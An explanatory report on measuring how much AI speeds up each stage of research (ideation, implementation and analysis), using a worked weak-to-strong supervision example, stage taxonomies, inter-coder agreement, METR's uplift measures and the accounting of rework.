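# Measuring AI Uplift at Each Stage of Research: Ideation, Implementation and Analysis

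## What uplift by research stage means and why it is measured

In research, AI uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. A person who finishes in one month what would otherwise have taken two has an uplift of 2. Uplift can be measured for a whole job or for a single stage, meaning a kind of work that recurs through a project. Research can be divided simply into three stages: ideation (choosing problems, framing hypotheses and designing studies), implementation (writing code, building datasets and running experiments) and analysis (interpreting results, deciding which to trust and drawing conclusions). Measuring them separately is useful because AI seems to speed them up unevenly. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter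 of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of the code became a new bottleneck.

### One project from question to conclusion

People may have to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study a stand-in for this problem now by having a weak model train a stronger one. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. AI systems ran the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In a smaller version with made-up timings, one researcher working alone takes 40 working days without AI.

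She spends the first 8 days on ideation. She reads earlier work and settles on the hypothesis that the strong model will learn more if it trains only on the answers the weak model is confident about. She also decides how to score the result. The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% after training on the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap. A chatbot can summarise papers, produce twenty rival hypotheses and look for holes in the design, but she still has to decide which hypothesis to spend the next month and a half on.

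Implementation takes 20 days. She builds a set of questions, writes the training code, runs it on several pairs of models and restarts the runs that crash. She can hand much of this work to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often while its user does something else. The agent writes the code, launches the runs, reads the error messages and tries again.

The remaining 12 days go to analysis. Suppose filtered training recovers more of the gap than unfiltered training. Confidence may pick out better answers, or the filter may have changed the mix of questions so that the strong model trained on easier ones. She has to think of the second explanation, devise a check for it, and then judge whether a method that works on small models could work on large ones. An agent can draw the plots and run the check in an afternoon. It can also suggest explanations, but somebody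 has to judge them.

The stages rarely follow one another this neatly, since an odd result on day 25 can send her back to ideation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses finer divisions, sorting the work of AI companies into six categories and over sixty tasks.

Her project belongs to alignment research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, rather than unintended and undesirable goals. Empirical alignment work attacks the problem with experiments on actual models, as she does. Conceptual alignment work uses arguments, definitions and sometimes proofs. It asks, for instance, what it would mean for a system to be honest, or whether a given way of training could reward deception. The two lean on each other.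 Her experiment is only interesting if a weak model supervising a strong one resembles a person supervising a superhuman system, and no number of training runs will settle that. A purely conceptual project may contain almost no code at all, so a coding agent that transforms her month could leave a conceptual researcher's month roughly as it was. (A model that is good at proofs might do rather more for the conceptual researcher.)

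### The comparison with no AI

A stage speedup is the time a stage takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, at equal quality. If an AI agent cuts a researcher's implementation time from 20 days to 4, the stage speedup is 5. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the same kind of ratio in a note on how people switch between tasks. The result differs for the tasks people did before AI, the tasks they do now and the value of what they produce.

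The ratio's numerator, her time without AI, is hard to measure because it is a counterfactual. She does the project only once, so the 20 days can only be estimated, for example from her own guess, a colleague's time on similar work, or her pace last year. Any of these can be wrong. The colleague may be slower than she is. Last year she had less experience, and probably less computing power; OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, attaches this caveat to its count of experiments per researcher. And if she took on the project only because she had AI, then without it she would have done a different project or none, and the ratio compares her month with one that would never have happened.

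The definition also specifies "at equal quality" because a mistake made in one stage can take up time in another. Suppose the agent builds the question set in a day but leaves duplicates across the training and test questions. Three days into the analysis, the researcher notices that her scores are too good, traces the fault and has the agent repeat the runs overnight. The project takes 27 days instead of the 24 it would have taken with a clean dataset. A timesheet would show a large speedup in implementation and an unexplained slowdown in analysis. Anyone who timed only the coding would miss the delay, because it occurred during analysis.

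### Why one overall figure misleads

Implementation takes 20 of the original 40 days. If AI reduced that to zero, she would still need 8 days for ideation and 12 for analysis, so the project would take 20 days. A better coding agent can therefore make the project at most twice as fast.

| Case | Ideation (days) | Implementation (days) | Analysis (days) | Total (days) | Whole-project speedup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
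| No AI | 8 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 1 |
| Implementation 5 times faster | 8 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 1.67 |
| Implementation free | 8 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Every stage 1.67 times faster | 4.8 | 12 | 7.2 | 24 | 1.67 |

The projects in the second and last rows both take 24 days, so a study that reported only the overall figure would give 1.67 for each. But the two projects would gain most from speeding up different stages. In the second row, doubling the speed of analysis would save another 6 days, and doubling the speed of implementation would save 2. In the last row, the same speedups would save 3.6 days in analysis and 6 in implementation.

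Computer scientists call the ceiling Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who wrote in 1967 about the limits of speeding up a computation by splitting it among processors. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to AI companies. They argue that once agents do most of the work, the work people still do by hand limits the overall speed, and each further step a company automates brings a larger speedup than the one before. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to automate the remaining steps.

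The same arithmetic makes the eightfold rise in code look strange. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what that rise implies about uplift, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In the simplest case, if an engineer spends half the day on things other than code, and every piece of code needs its full share of that other work, even infinitely fast coding can only double the amount of code. For faster coding alone to produce an eightfold rise, coding must have filled at least seven-eighths of the day beforehand. Otherwise, the other work must also have sped up, or people would not have bothered to write much of the extra code before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

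A reasonable objection to this argument is that people change their projects when one part becomes much faster. If implementation took no time, our researcher could deliberate less over which hypothesis to test and just run all twenty tests. She could also plan her next study while the agents work. Anthropic argues similarly that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again) and depends mainly on how many experiments people can run and how fast. If so, running more experiments can partly substitute for good ideation, and the ceiling of 2 is too low.

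Twenty experiments produce twenty results, and someone has to work out which are real. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and it names computing power as another limit that may become more restrictive as others ease. How far one stage can substitute for another probably varies a lot between fields, and an overall uplift figure doesn't measure this.

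### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have four main sources to draw on: time records, randomised trials, surveys and usage logs.

A time record shows how a researcher spends her working hours. She can keep one by hand or have software do it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of possible measures of automation in AI research and development, proposes a tool that uses AI to classify what is on the screen. In the example, time records would supply the split of 8, 20 and 12 days. They can also reveal a shift from writing code to checking an agent's code, which Chan and colleagues would count as strong evidence that automation has taken hold. However, they do not show how long the work would have taken without AI. They also miss good ideas that come during a walk, and they count an hour of exhausting review the same as an hour of idle scrolling.

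Randomised trials address the counterfactual directly by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. The two groups of tasks should then be alike on average except for the use of AI, so the difference in average completion time estimates AI's effect. This works well for tasks with a clear finish, such as "make this training code run on two machines". Open-ended work, such as spending several days deciding what to study, is much harder to randomise. Participants can also bias a trial unintentionally. In an update on its own trial of software developers, METR (2026) reported that some withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removes from the trial the tasks where AI probably helps most.

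Surveys rely on self-report, a person's own account of what AI did for them. Respondents typically estimate their percentage speedup on a given kind of task, or how many hours a week the tools save. Surveys are cheap to run and can cover any stage, including thinking that leaves no trace on a computer. But respondents have to imagine working without AI and then put a number on the difference. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had changed the value of their work, and published its reasons for doubting the size of their answers alongside the results.

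Usage logs are the records that AI tools generate as people use them, such as requests, session lengths and the amount of text an agent produces. They cover thousands of people at once and don't rely on anyone's memory. OpenAI has sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through to communicating findings. But logs record what the AI did, which can be a poor guide to what the researcher gained. An agent that watches a training run all night may produce a lot of text but save her only ten minutes. One sentence from a chatbot, pointing out before she starts that the question set is flawed, could save most of her 20 days of implementation. OpenAI says its simpler counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

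Implementation is the easiest stage to observe with nearly all of these methods, because coding produces files, timestamps and tests that pass or fail. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, also mainly cover software engineering and do little to measure how well AI generates and prioritises ideas. The best evidence therefore tends to be about implementation, where the gains are already most visible.

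### Who wants the figures

AI companies want to know how much of their own research they have automated and what is holding up the rest. As OpenAI points out, a failure at any one step can constrain the whole loop, so an average over all the steps does little to identify the one that needs attention. These measurements can also inform safety decisions. Anthropic used a staff survey about its model in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section and judged that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the granularity of the questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies compare the gains of safety teams with those of teams that make models more capable. They worry that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure, in which case AI would widen the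 gap between the two kinds of research.

Governments also have to make decisions, such as what companies must report and whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. A single uplift figure for the whole company would not help much with the second decision. Pistillo and colleagues want policymakers to see, in particular, how far agents have taken over setting research direction. They complain that companies now disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics.

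Forecasters need to estimate how much greater staff productivity speeds up overall progress, and they disagree about this. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to claims about one of Anthropic's models, calls this estimate far too high and guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough.

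Funders and research leads often have to decide whom to hire. Suppose the lead of our researcher's group can afford one more person, either an engineer who would halve the time spent on implementation or an analyst whose research judgement would halve the time spent on analysis. If AI has already made implementation 5 times faster, the engineer would save 2 days per project and the analyst would save 6. But suppose the true speedup is only 1.25 times, and the group believes it is 5 because coding feels so much quicker now. Implementation then still takes 16 days and the engineer would save 8 of them, so hiring the analyst would be a mistake.

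## Defining the stages of research

The split of 8, 20 and 12 days in the weak-supervision example assumes that somebody can tell where one stage ends and the next begins. In practice, an observer can't easily say whether a researcher at a terminal is fixing code (implementation) or working out why a result looks odd (analysis). If two people assign her hours to stages and disagree about cases like this, the time shares depend partly on who did the assigning.

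Coders can classify each half-hour of work by its intended product, meaning what the researcher would have had at the end if the work had gone well. Ideation starts from questions and earlier work and produces a design that someone else could carry out. Implementation starts from the design and produces results. Analysis starts from results and produces a claim, or a decision about what to believe. Coders who classify by the tool on the screen will put everything done in the terminal under implementation, including a lot of thinking that belongs under ideation or analysis.

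### Epoch AI's taxonomy

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, 2026) proposes a much more detailed scheme that also gives each category its own inputs and outputs. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its closest entry to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose tasks are so broad that the first would cover nearly anything a programmer does.

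The three drew up a long list of tasks from a literature review and their own brainstorming, then grouped the tasks into six categories. OpenAI has sorted its agents' output into these categories and gives a short definition of each. The categories map roughly onto the three stages as follows.

| Category | What it covers | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Ideation, though dropping a project after a bad result is partly analysis |
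| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Ideation for the ideas, implementation for the specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets | Implementation |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Implementation |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, external work | Analysis, though reading other people's work is often ideation |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | None |

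Each category has subcategories. Run, for example, consists of monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the public service reliable. The three split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They used even finer divisions for tasks that need research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They considered organising everything by the usual phases of model development (pre-training, post-training and inference), but decided against it, partly because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared in several phases.

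The splitting rule is the most useful part of the taxonomy for measuring uplift because it separates tasks that AI speeds up by very different amounts. But the post reports no test of whether two people would put the same hour of work in the same category. Its authors call the taxonomy a first attempt and want later versions to have less overlap and fewer gaps. Epoch AI notes that the post gives their views and not necessarily the organisation's.

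The authors also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic has since used this scale on its own work records. These ratings don't measure how much AI speeds up a stage. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task under a person's supervision, which may save that person nine-tenths of the time, or almost none if supervising is laborious.

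### Coarser schemes

Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, working out what to try next). Engineering corresponds fairly well to implementation. Research combines ideation and analysis, but the boundary is somewhat loose because Anthropic also counts carrying out a well-specified experiment as research. Anthropic reports that its model Claude matches skilled humans at carrying out such experiments but falls well short of them at choosing goals, so by Epoch's rule research should be split.

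Thomas Kwa's model of the eightfold rise in code uses a coarser division, between coding and everything else, so time spent choosing a hypothesis falls in the same category as time spent in a budget meeting.

Academic schemes usually have more stages, and they differ most in how they treat analysis. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), an economics chapter on scientific productivity, divides hypothesis generation into three stages, which produce a question, an idea and a design, followed by a single testing stage. Measuring uplift by these stages would presumably give one figure for both running an experiment and interpreting it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for academic research, lists eight stages, extending to posters and social media, but also puts coding and the interpretation of results in the same stage. *Dr. Claw* (Song,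 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a workspace for doing research with agents, names results analysis as one of five core operations, but elsewhere divides research into ideation, experiment and publication, with no separate stage for analysis.

Researchers use "design" to mean different things, so two studies could both report a large gain in design without measuring any of the same work. Chan and colleagues divide research into four stages: ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. They roughly follow Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Their "designing experiments" stage includes writing and debugging code and collecting datasets, which fall under implementation in this report. For Agrawal and colleagues, design comes before any test, and their example of a strong design aid is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the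 shapes of proteins.

| Scheme | Ideation | Implementation | Analysis | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research | Engineering | Research | Ideation as distinct from analysis |
| Kwa | Other work | Coding | Other work | The same, and research as distinct from meetings |
| Chan and colleagues | Ideas and priorities | Designing and running experiments | Analysing results | Planning a study as distinct from coding it |
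| Agrawal and colleagues | Question, idea, design | Testing | Testing | Running a test as distinct from interpreting it |
| Kong and colleagues | Ideas, literature review | Coding and experiments | Coding and experiments | The same |
| Song and colleagues, three-stage version | Ideation | Experiment | Experiment or publication | Any clear home for interpretation |

Recording time in fine categories and merging them later is safer than starting with coarse ones, which can't be split afterwards. Merging still requires mapping individual tasks to stages, because Epoch's Design and Analyse categories each span two stages.

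### Borderline activities

Debugging sometimes leads to a new hypothesis. Suppose a run's results look like nonsense, and the researcher spends the afternoon looking for a bug. She finds no bug, concludes that the weak model really is confident about the wrong questions, and forms a new hypothesis. Under the intended-product rule, her time counts as implementation while she is trying to get a working run, as analysis once she believes the result and asks what it means, and as ideation when she starts to frame the new hypothesis. If an annotator labeled the whole afternoon ideation because of how it ended, her ideation would look slow whenever debugging happened to lead to a new hypothesis.

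Reading is also classified by its purpose. A researcher may read a paper to choose a question (ideation), a manual to get a library working (implementation) or a rival's results to see whether they show the same anomaly (analysis). Kong and colleagues treat literature review as a separate stage, which makes activities easier to classify but doesn't record what the reading was for. General reading that isn't for a particular project belongs in a fourth category, "other", which has to be included in the total, or the shares of the three stages will be too high.

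Time spent waiting for compute should be recorded as both elapsed time and working time. An overnight training run may take 12 hours of elapsed time but only ten minutes of a researcher's attention. Stage shares of working time should include only those ten minutes, plus any time she spends watching the screen. If she plans her next study while the run finishes, the planning counts as ideation. Elapsed time still affects when the project finishes, so it goes in a separate column. A stage speedup must compare the same kind of time with and without AI, because an agent that restarts crashed runs overnight could halve the elapsed time while saving her hardly any work.

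Reviewing AI output probably matters most, because there is more of it every year. Song and colleagues cite studies in which verifying output and keeping track of context account for most of the effort of working with AI. Review time is best recorded under the stage of the work being reviewed, with a flag to mark it as review. In the running example, an agent cuts implementation from 20 days to 4. Suppose the researcher spends 1.5 of those 4 days reading the agent's code. Counting that time as analysis would reduce implementation to 2.5 days and raise analysis from 12 days to 13.5. The implementation speedup would rise from 5 to 8, and analysis would appear to have slowed down even though it hasn't changed. A separate review stage would have no baseline from which to compute a speedup, because she spent no time reviewing an agent's code before she had an agent.

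Kong and colleagues separate writing from the production of results because, they argue, it organises evidence and argument and goes well beyond formatting. They are right, but this means that a writing stage mixes thinking about the research with wording the paper. A researcher who drafts her results section and finds that the main claim doesn't follow, for example, has been doing analysis. Coders can't observe her thinking, but they can check the draft's version history. The time counts as analysis or ideation if a claim or a plan changed during the session, and as "other" if only the wording changed.

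### Conceptual alignment work

These rules depend heavily on the experiment, which separates the work before it from the work after it. Conceptual alignment work may have no experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to define honesty for an AI system. She proposes that a system is honest if it never asserts what it believes to be false. Within five minutes she thinks of a counterexample, a system that misleads people by choosing which truths to mention. She adds a condition about what the system intends its listener to believe, then notices that a teacher who simplifies might now count as dishonest. She has to decide whether the definition is wrong or the teacher really is being dishonest. By lunchtime she has revised and tested the definition a dozen times, and one paragraph of her notes contains the framing, the argument and the check.

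Half-hour blocks can't separate ideation from analysis in a theorist's work, and shorter blocks wouldn't help much, because a good counterexample is often also the new idea. Her implementation time comes out near zero, even though writing out a proof in full is laborious. If a coder labels that work "implementation", the label means something different than it does for an empirical researcher, and an average across the two means very little.

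It is more honest to report conceptual projects separately, with one figure for the interleaved work and others only for parts that can be clearly isolated, such as literature searches, long proofs and final write-ups. Epoch's splitting rule suggests also separating the search for candidate counterexamples from the judgment of which ones matter, since AI could plausibly get good at the first well before the second. Two coders probably could not make that distinction reliably from a page of notes, so the researcher herself may have to do the coding.

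### One day under two schemes

Here is an invented eight-hour day for the empirical researcher, coded by the intended-product rule and by Epoch's categories.

| Activity | Hours | Three stages | Epoch category |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Reads papers to find a follow-up question | 1.0 | Ideation | Analyse |
| Chooses between two follow-ups | 0.5 | Ideation | Decide |
| Writes a specification for the agent's code | 1.0 | Implementation | Design |
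| Reviews and corrects the agent's code | 1.5 | Implementation | Build |
| Restarts a crashed run | 0.5 | Implementation | Run |
| Works out why the scores are so high | 1.5 | Analysis | Analyse |
| Drafts the results and changes the main claim | 1.5 | Analysis | Communicate |
| Posts a status update | 0.5 | Other | Communicate |

The three-stage coding gives 1.5 hours of ideation (19%), 3 of implementation (38%), 3 of analysis (38%) and half an hour of other work (6%). Merging Epoch's categories in the obvious way, with Decide and Design as ideation and Build and Run as implementation, gives 1.5 hours of ideation, 2 of implementation (25%), 2.5 of analysis (31%) and 2 of communication (25%). The ideation totals match by coincidence, since the only time both codings count as ideation is the half-hour in which she chose a follow-up. If implementation took no time, her 8-hour day would shrink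 to 5 hours under the first coding and 6 under the second, so speeding up implementation alone could make her at most 1.6 or 1.33 times faster overall, respectively.

Two people can also differ within one scheme. Cut the day into 16 half-hour blocks and give them to a second coder who knows the three stages but not the rules for borderline cases. He files the three blocks of code review under analysis and the three blocks of drafting under "other". The coders agree on 10 blocks of 16, or 62.5%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

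κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of blocks on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same labels at random. This second share is the product of the two coders' shares for each label, summed over the labels. Across the 16 blocks, the first coder used ideation 3 times, implementation 6, analysis 6 and other once, and the second used them 3, 3, 6 and 4 times. So pₑ is (9 + 18 + 36 + 4) / 256, or about 0.26, and kappa is about 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. If the second coder adopts the rule for reviewing AI output, agreement rises to 13 blocks and kappa to about 0.75.

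Before that correction, each coder counted 3 hours of analysis, but they agreed on only half of those hours. Matching time shares are therefore poor evidence that coders agree, so a study should compare their codes block by block.

Kappa is known to be low when one label dominates, even if coders mostly agree. Suppose that each coder labels 15 of the 16 blocks implementation and one block analysis, but they pick different blocks for analysis. They agree on 87.5% of the day, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who use one label nearly all the time would agree about that often by chance. A week of nothing but programming can produce this result even with careful coders. One day is also far too small a sample, since a single dispute about a long activity counts as three disagreements. A study should have both coders label many days from different kinds of project, and publish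 kappa with the full table of which labels they confused.

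## Choosing what counts as a gain

Even if two coders agree on every half-hour, the size of a speedup depends on which work it covers. A researcher who gets an agent doesn't just move faster through her old to-do list. She drops some tasks, picks up others and does a lot more of whatever the agent is good at. In a note from May 2026, METR therefore distinguishes three measures:

- Old-task uplift: take the tasks a person would do if AI were not available, and divide the time they take without AI by the time they take with it.
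- New-task uplift: do the same division for the tasks the person does now that AI is available.
- Value uplift: the factor by which the worth of the person's output rises, after they have rearranged their work around AI.

The uplift in the weak-supervision example is old-task uplift, because the researcher does the same project with and without the agent. The time falls from 40 days to 24, an uplift of 1.67.

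### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an 8-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

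With AI, the old tasks would take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. Measuring the uplift in value requires a formula for what a day's output is worth, and METR chooses the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. By this formula, value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 after, an increase of 41%.

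In a more extreme example, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Under the same value formula, the engineer still does best by splitting the day evenly.

| | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours per pull request without AI | 1 | 5 |
| Hours per pull request with AI | 0.5 | 1 |
| Documents and pull requests per day without AI | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0.8 |
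| Documents and pull requests per day with AI | 4 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Old-task uplift | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| New-task uplift | 50% | 200% |

In the harsher case, the engineer could honestly claim to be either 1.67 or 3 times as fast. The value figure also depends on the formula. If documents and pull requests were only useful in pairs, the engineer in the milder case would keep writing equal numbers of both, and all three measures would be 33%.

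### Why value uplift lies between the other two

In the milder case, the engineer can finish the old tasks in 6 hours with AI, so they could do 1.33 times as much of the same mix in a full day. The value of the day's work can therefore rise by at least a third. If the engineer picks a different mix, that mix must be worth even more.

The new mix is worth at most 1.5 times the old. Before AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in an 8-hour day. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one.

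Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general form:

Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀ ≤ u(x₁) / u(x₀) ≤ Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Here t is the time it takes to do one task of a given kind, x is the number of tasks of that kind the person does, and u is the value of the whole mix. The subscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with AI, and the sums run over all kinds of task.

Economists know this as a result about price indices, with the time a task takes in place of a price. A statistician can measure how much falling prices have helped a shopper by pricing either last year's basket or this year's at both years' prices. Shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so last year's basket understates the benefit and this year's overstates it. METR credits these inequalities to the economist Alexander Konüs, who published them in 1924.

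The gap between the two measures can be large. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who used to buy no gold gains nothing if we measure by what they bought before. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, so the invention seems to have doubled their income. Cunningham suspects that his own use of AI is similar. He guesses that it lets him fit 16 hours of work into an 8-hour day, but that this is mostly work he wouldn't otherwise spend time on, such as fact checking and literature reviews.

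The proof needs strong assumptions. Doing twice as much of everything must be worth twice as much, and people must choose the most valuable mix of tasks, which requires knowing how much AI speeds up each one. METR notes that people act on the speedup they perceive, and may also use a tool today mainly to get better at it. Suppose AI halves the time documents take and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and switches to spending 6 hours on pull requests and 2 on documents. Old-task uplift is still 33%, but new-task uplift is only 25% and value uplift, by the same formula, is 22%.

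People may also not use the time they save to do more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey study, found a correlation of 0.008 between the time workers saved with generative AI and the change in their output. Workers spent much of the saved time on leisure on the job.

### Work done only because it is cheap

METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick and that add much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. METR's survey write-up describes an academic who spends 4 hours of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the other 90% of the week's work, new-task uplift is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, even if the website adds little value.

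Our researcher has similar temptations. She asks the agent for an interactive dashboard of her results, which takes half a day instead of 10 days by hand. She also runs an extra ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see whether it mattered. Nobody doubted this component, and the test takes half a day instead of 5 days. Her new-task uplift is then (40 + 15) / (24 + 1) = 2.2. If neither extra changes what she or anyone else concludes, she has produced the same research in 25 days instead of 40, an uplift of 1.6. That is lower than her old-task uplift of 1.67 because she spent a day on the extras.

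Cunningham and Whitfill argue that not having done a task before is evidence that it was worth little relative to the time it would have taken. One of them started building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. This felt like a huge gain because months of work had shrunk to minutes, but he had never thought the apps were worth months of work. By the same reasoning, the dashboard was worth less than 10 days to our researcher, but new-task uplift counts all 10 as a gain, and there is no upper limit to this kind of overstatement.

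But this only sets an upper limit on the value of a new task, and that limit can be high. An ablation that rules out the easier-questions explanation for her result could be the most valuable half-day of the project, even if she could never have spared 5 days for it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included dashboards, but also documentation, testing and exploratory work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found a similar mixture at the software company JetBrains. Technical staff reported that coding agents had saved them time in 91% of evaluations, with a median saving of 10 hours that week. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible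 value". Some of that work may prove valuable later, but it is too early to tell how much.

Cunningham suggests a few ways to find such tasks. A study can ask people which tasks they would still choose without AI. It can also attach a chore to each task, such as solving CAPTCHAs for a few minutes, and see which tasks people drop. If our researcher gives up her dashboard rather than solve CAPTCHAs for five minutes, the dashboard was not worth 10 days to her.

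### The same problem inside a stage

Dividing research into stages doesn't remove the problem, because each stage contains its own mix of tasks. Suppose the researcher's 20 days of implementation used to cover ten small variations on an existing run, at 1 day each, and two experiments that needed a new question set, at 5 days each. An agent makes the variations 10 times faster and the other experiments twice as fast. The original twelve experiments now take 6 days instead of 20, so her old-task uplift is 3.3. If she keeps spending 10 days on each kind, she can run 100 variations and 4 experiments with new question sets. These would have taken 120 days by hand, so her new-task uplift is 6. Simply counting experiments would show a nearly ninefold increase, from 12 to 104.

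The amount she learns may increase by less than any of these figures. If the variations only repeat one comparison with different random starting points, running ten times as many reduces the random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but does not correct any flaw they all share.

Analyses can multiply in the same way. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two coding agents with human teams on a replication exercise. The human teams planned about 10 analyses each on average, while the agents planned about 19 or 20 per run. One agent produced a total of 1,058 estimates, more than three-quarters of which were statistically non-significant. These estimates provide far less evidence than 1,058 independent results would, although a null result can be informative and trying many specifications is a good way to check whether a finding is fragile.

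Trying many approaches can also help when only the best result matters. A researcher at Anthropic described running many copies of Claude on different approaches to one problem. If one approach works, the failures do little harm, and the value of the batch depends very little on how informative the average run was.

A study can easily mix the two baskets by accident. METR criticises Tamkin and McCrory (2025) for doing this when they estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory took the share of work affected, about 11%, from the old mix of tasks, but the time saving, 80%, from conversations that people chose to have with Claude. A chatbot may well help someone translate a paragraph five times faster without making all of a translator's work five times faster. A stage study would make the same mistake if it multiplied the share of time that implementation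 used to take by the speedup on whichever coding tasks people now hand to agents.

### Charging errors to their source

A stage may also be fast only because it passes its errors on. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a stopwatch view, which measures time saved up to the point when the worker hands over the product, with a ledger view, which also counts the errors that get through. In its example, two analysts have the same AI-drafted brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks the brief, fixes the figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in 6. Under the stopwatch view, the second analyst does much better, because the uncorrected errors don't count.

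The remedy is to label every block of rework with both the stage in which the researcher did it and the stage whose output was faulty, and to use the second label when computing stage speedups. Rework includes finding the fault, fixing it and repeating any later work that it spoiled. In the example of the duplicated questions, counting the 3 lost days under analysis lowers the analysis speedup to 12/15 = 0.8. Counting them under implementation instead raises implementation time to 7 days, lowers its speedup from 5 to about 2.9, and returns the analysis speedup to 1.

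Coders need to treat the no-AI baseline the same way, since people leave duplicates in datasets too. They also have to distinguish faults from disappointing results. A hypothesis that turns out to be false is not rework, because the experiment was meant to test it. If the agent correctly implemented a muddled specification, coders should assign the rework to the stage that produced the specification. Some cases will remain unclear, and it is better to report those hours as unassigned than to force them into a stage.

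Other people often do the rework. Agarwal and colleagues found that 55% of respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and that they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. The survey's question about hours saved did not include this time, and a study that records only the author's hours will also miss it.

Gains also have to be measured over a long enough period. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated code needed more automated test cycles before release than human-written code, but that engineers then reverted it less often. Its downsides appeared later, in maintenance and computing overhead, so rework in the first week would give a poor estimate of the total.

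Some errors never cause rework because nobody finds them. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work done with and without AI, and then a break-even defect cost:

break-even cost = time saved per task / increase in the share of tasks with an undetected error

Suppose an agent saves 4 days on each question set but leaves an undetected fault in 20 more sets out of every 100. It breaks even if each extra fault wastes an average of 4 / 0.2 = 20 days. The agent is still well worth using if a fault typically wastes 3 days of analysis, but not if it typically leads another group to spend three months building on a false result.

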